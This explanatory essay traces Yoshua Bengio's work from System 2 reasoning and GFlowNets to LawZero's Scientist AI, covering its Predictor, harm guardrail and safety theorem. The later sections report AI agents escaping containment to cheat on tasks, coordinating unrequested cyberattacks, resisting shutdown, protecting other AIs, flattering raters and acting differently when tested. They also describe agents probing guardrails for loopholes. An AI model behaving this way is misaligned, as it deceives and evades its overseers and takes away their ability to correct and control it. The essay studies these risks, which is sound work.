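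Bengio and Hu argued that a language model uses one network for two different jobs: storing a world model, or knowledge of how things work, and inference, or finding answers that fit that knowledge. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go like a champion takes a very large network. They argued that a world model should be compact, because a large one can fit chance patterns in limited data. The inference network can safely be huge, because the world model can generate unlimited practice questions for it and check its answers.

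They proposed to train the inference network as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method from Bengio's group. A GFlowNet builds an object in small steps, such as a molecule one atom at a time, and a scoring function gives the finished object a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to get the highest reward it can, whereas a GFlowNet learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If the only possible molecules had rewards of 6, 3 and 1, an ideal GFlowNet would make them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

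GFlowNets are useful when several answers are plausible. If the reward measures how well a hypothesis fits both prior beliefs and the data, the samples follow the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating those beliefs on the data. Bengio's colleagues had already used GFlowNets to sample whole causal graphs, whereas the 2019 method estimated the probability of a single arrow. A system that samples this way should also indicate uncertainty when the data are inconclusive. In *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason*, an essay for DeepLearning.AI, Bengio had complained that current systems were often "highly confident that their decision is right, even when it's wrong".

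### Reasoning by another route

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the model learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to break problems into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach when one failed. The announcement does not mention causal modules, a separate world model or GFlowNets.

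On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more computing time for its answers. A version trained further for programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

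Bengio responded in the Financial Times on November 19, 2024, with *AI can learn to think before it speaks* (Bengio, 2024). He called the lack of internal deliberation a long-standing weakness of AI and described o1's advance in terms of System 1 and System 2. He and many of his colleagues now thought it possible that AI would soon reason about as well as people do. He called time spent thinking "a new form of computational scaling", alongside more data and larger models. He wrote that o1 was probably only a first step, since it still struggled with complex planning. He did not discuss his earlier forecasts about scale in the article.

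In some ways o1 resembles what Bengio had been asking for. It reasons sequentially in words, and each step influences the next, as each "thought" does in the consciousness prior. Bengio and Hu had suggested, as a short-term measure, that language models might learn to generate "an inner voice". But they had expected robust reasoning to need further inductive biases, whereas o1's reasoning improved a great deal through training on a chain of thought.

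### How the predictions turned out

Whether scale was enough depends partly on what "scaling" means. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the industry first used the word for parameters, computing power and data, and later also for reinforcement learning and thinking time. In the earlier sense, Bengio was right that something was missing, because o1 needed a new kind of training. But this does not support his more specific claim about which additions were necessary.

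Mathematics is the clearest case against that claim. OpenAI credited o1's reasoning to reinforcement learning, not to any of the biases that Goyal and Bengio had listed, and o1 scored about six times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics exam. Bengio had held that existing kinds of networks were bad at combining knowledge in new ways. AIME problems usually require combining familiar facts in an unfamiliar way, so o1's results count against that view, although the exam covers a narrow range of skills.

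The o1 results are weaker evidence against his doubts about reliability. With one attempt at each problem, o1 still got about a quarter of the exam wrong. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score, so its answers to the same problem must sometimes have differed. In his Financial Times article, Bengio still listed the poor coherence of answers among AI's major weaknesses. He had also complained that models are overconfident because they cannot tell when they are wrong. Exam scores do not measure this, and OpenAI's announcement gave no measurement of it.

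Some mathematical systems fit Bengio and Hu's diagnosis quite well. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Bengio mentioned in the Financial Times. It uses a large network to search for proofs and writes them for Lean, a program that checks every step against a compact set of exact rules. The network can guess wrongly thousands of times because Lean rejects every faulty proof. No comparable program can check an answer about an obscure historical event. In mathematics, people had already written down the compact part that Bengio and Hu wanted machines to learn. Marcus could fairly call the combination of network and checker a hybrid, since Lean is a symbolic program.

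No one has yet tested, at the scale of today's leading models, whether a machine can learn such a world model for everyday knowledge or whether separating it from inference would make answers more reliable. The claim that causal modules would let a system adapt from fewer examples is also untested at that scale. A fair test would give a modular network and an ordinary one the same amount of computation, then compare them on unfamiliar tasks with little data, where Goyal and Bengio expected inductive biases to matter most.

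## Why Bengio turned to the risks of capable AI

During the System 2 program, Bengio worried mainly about what people would do with AI. In his 2018 interview with MIT Technology Review, he discussed autonomous weapons and the concentration of wealth and power. He told Nature in April 2019 that killer drones were a serious concern and that authoritarian governments could abuse AI for surveillance. In his 2018 conversation with Martin Ford, he treated AI that escapes human control as a distant question, worth some academic study but less pressing than these harms.

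His technical views made this position easy to hold. In 2019 he was telling audiences that trained networks understood the world only superficially, and systems that failed when it snowed did not seem like a threat.

### The change after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, Bengio said the chatbot had made him realize that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

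He was harder on himself in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter that the newsletter Transformer published that October. He wrote that he had minimized his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time.

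Only the first of these accounts depends on new evidence. ChatGPT changed Bengio's estimate of how soon capable AI would arrive, but the main arguments that such AI would be hard to control were at least a decade old. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened to them earlier.

Bengio and Marcus both signed the March 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading labs did not pause, and Bengio went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. Before the second edition came out a year later, he told the publication Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

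Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he did so because of evidence that leading models were becoming capable of deception, hacking and self-preservation. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). On September 16, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to its work.

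### Goals that nobody specified

On September 11, 2026, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post explaining how he thinks such behavior arises. Over the previous several months, AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

Bengio's argument starts with the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to imitate human writing. People wrote that text while pursuing their own goals, so the patterns the model learns reflect some of those goals. Self-preservation, for example, is a common theme in human writing.

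Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded behavior more likely. Companies reward a model for correct answers, for completing tasks with software tools, and for responses that human raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the behavior persists. Raters often score flattery above an unwelcome truth, so training for approval produces flattery. A model can also win approval by hiding information from raters.

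Some goals, which researchers call instrumental goals, are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Avoiding shutdown is one of them, because a system can't finish its task after someone shuts it down. A system that searches well for ways to finish may therefore find ways to avoid shutdown, even though nobody rewarded it for surviving. Larger models trained for longer search better, so Bengio expects such misbehavior to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

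Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses, and it is hard to separate the effects of imitation from those of reward, because both could lead a model to resist shutdown. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin said he would have worried more about reward. Bengio replied by citing experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He saw no obvious benefit to the model in doing this, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. But in his September post he argues that agents with overlapping goals have reason to cooperate, so a model might instead protect another AI because that AI is useful to it.

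The prediction about severity is the least certain part of the argument. A more capable model may be better at pursuing unintended goals, but it may also better understand what its developers want, and developers may find ways to train the unintended goals out. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the current methods will fail, but he objects that nobody can guarantee they will work either. He also argues that the most advanced models can recognize a test and behave differently to pass it. He considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, so his case for a new method requires only serious doubt about the current ones.

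### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun rejects much of this. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They wrote that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved under competition, and that AI, which did not, would lack one unless someone built it in. LeCun argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Later that year he called the discussion of existential risk premature, saying that no one yet had a design for a machine that could learn as well as a cat.

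Bengio's September argument answers the point about evolution. A machine doesn't need an inherited survival instinct to try to stay in operation if doing so helps it finish its task. It also learns from text written by people, who do have that instinct. LeCun's point about timing was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Be Giant reports that leading models have since escaped their test environments and hacked into other organizations.

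LeCun also proposes a remedy, building AI that plans toward explicit objectives, including safety guardrails. He and Bengio agree that the current approach needs replacing, but they differ on whether engineers can write objectives that hold up when a very capable system searches for ways around them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) wrote that a definition of harm strong enough to withstand such a search would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", the problem of making AI do what people intend. They would rather train a system that pursues no objective in the world.

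### A machine that estimates what is true

They call this system Scientist AI. Its core is a neural network, the Predictor, which receives a statement y and some context x and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Q is the Predictor's answer and D is the training data. P₀ is the prior, which favors simple causal models of the world. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on anyone's preferences about the outcome. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor.

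An ordinary language model learns to predict text, so the best continuation of a flat-Earth website is more flat-Earth text. For Scientist AI, software would first turn most of the same raw text into "communication acts", records that a particular source made a particular claim at a particular time. It would reserve a separate format for facts, including direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements.

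The paper's example is the Flat Earth Society's claim, in its FAQ, that gravity is explained by the Earth constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². Scientist AI would record that the society stated this in 2025, which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. It would then look for the best explanation of why the society said so. The training procedure forces it to consider whether the claim is true, as well as other explanations, such as that a group of people share a false belief for social reasons.

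Suppose, for example, that the system starts with a 50% probability that the Earth is flat, and that a community of flat-Earth believers would exist with probability 90% if the Earth were flat and 30% if it were round. If the community would post the same things in either case, even a thousand posts are evidence only that it exists. They can therefore multiply the odds of a flat Earth by at most 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the probability to at most 75%.

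Measurements show that gravity is about 0.5% weaker at the equator than at the poles. A spinning globe should show this difference, but a disk accelerating upward should give the same reading everywhere. If the measurements are 1,000 times as likely on a globe, the odds of a flat Earth fall to 3 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.3%. A system that treated every post as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by 3, would need only seven posts to outweigh the measurements.

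All this depends on the tagging, for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no completed algorithm. Deciding what counts as a fact is hard. Their own example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", yet they also want to treat the scientific theories that people communicate as claims. The software should choose "claim" when in doubt, which is cautious but leaves subjects such as history and psychology with almost no tagged facts. In those subjects, the network would have to learn the difference between "true" and "often said" by generalizing from other fields. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would, because one underlying fact can explain many separate reports, but they list this as an assumption that needs testing.

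### System 1 and System 2 again

The Predictor can answer a question in two ways, which the paper names after Kahneman's two systems. In System 1, a single pass through the network gives a fast estimate. Bengio and colleagues warn that this estimate may be incoherent or fail on unfamiliar data, a complaint Bengio also made about deep learning in the 2019 keynote. In System 2, another trained model, the Explainer, generates a few intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

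Suppose someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a simpler statement that would help to prove it. The Predictor gives the simpler statement a probability of 80%. It gives the conjecture 95% if that statement is true and 10% if it is false. The slower answer is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

If the fast answer was 50%, the Predictor's answers are inconsistent, which training is meant to correct. In practice, the system would average over several sets of sampled statements, which it could show the user as its explanation.

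This is the consciousness prior, in which only a few elements at a time enter a "thought", except that the elements are now sentences. Other parts of the old program also return. The system's hypotheses about the world are causal models, and in the paper, the mechanisms behind past data must also govern the future. Separating the Explainer from the Predictor resembles Bengio and Hu's 2023 proposal to separate inference from the world model.

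However, Bengio has changed his mind about where to put the inductive biases. The modular networks of 2019 had them in their architecture. Scientist AI could use the same kinds of networks as today's language models, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design changes only the training objective and the way the data are processed.

### Keeping consequences out of training

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. If a trusted AI publicly predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a company tested several predictors on the public and kept the most accurate one, it might end up with one that makes its own predictions come true.

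Scientist AI's training rules forbid this kind of selection. Developers fix the dataset before a training run, and nothing in the run may reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The paper calls this consequence invariance. The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its answers, because the paper treats the release of a prediction as an intervention. A released probability q should remain correct after its release:

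q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

"Do" marks the intervention. For the bank, both 5% and 90% might satisfy the equation, because customers would stay calm at 5% and panic at 90%. Code outside the Predictor would choose between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, and it could be written to pick the less harmful figure.

The same code contains a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set limit or more. If the probability of harm would rise from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. The guardrail needs a definition of harm, as LeCun's would. But Bengio and colleagues think an imperfect definition is acceptable here, because training never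 rewards the Predictor for satisfying it.

### What the proof covers

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above an acceptable level even behind the guardrail. The paper's main theorem limits how likely this is. It sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to how far they are from the honest target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the most by which training multiplies that fraction. At every step of training,

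probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. To show why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, which they suppose would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If each of these 10,000 errors occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the other errors, the fraction of Predictors that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

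The paper says this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, we can infer very little from the figure. A network uses the same parameters in every conversation, so a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of these errors together.

The argument about C is that nothing in training points toward dangerous Predictors, so training could favor them only by coincidence. This is plausible, and a real difference from training by human approval. Still, the paper concedes that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

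The theorem also doesn't cover harm from unintentional errors or misuse. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could miss a hazard that its data never revealed, and someone could use its accurate predictions to plan a crime. Another gap is that the Explainer exposes only the reasoning that the system can express in sentences. According to the paper, the network could have other beliefs that never appear there.

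### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Critics pointed out early on that someone could easily turn such a predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carrying out the action with the highest probability. Bengio now plans to do roughly this. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero would first use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, then build agents from it that keep its safety guarantees.

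Bengio sees a danger in training an agent separately from its guardrail, because a clever agent could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Part of his solution is to have the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so the system can refuse when it is unsure. This helps only if the Predictor can detect where it is unreliable. The paper acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare questions on which the Predictor is overconfident, and an agent looking for loopholes would have reason to seek out those questions. Bengio says he can extend the mathematics to agents, but the July 2026 paper does not cover their safety.

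### Whether it can compete

The system also has to appeal to companies. Bengio and colleagues argue that tagging adds information to the text and removes none, so a good Scientist AI could in principle predict words as well as a language model trained with the same data and computing power, though they have not verified this. Their design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so catching up with current models would be expensive. And it doesn't use rewards for results in the outside world, which companies use to train agents.

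Wiblin reports a related criticism, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match. Bengio's October letter gives some support to the worry about cost, since he wrote that LawZero planned to raise "billions more".

Experiments could settle some of these questions, but the July paper reports none on a working Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, mentions only that the team had proposed some. Later that month, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The paper also suggests a cheaper test, which is to train an existing language model further on tagged data with the new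 objective and see whether its reasoning becomes safer and more accurate.
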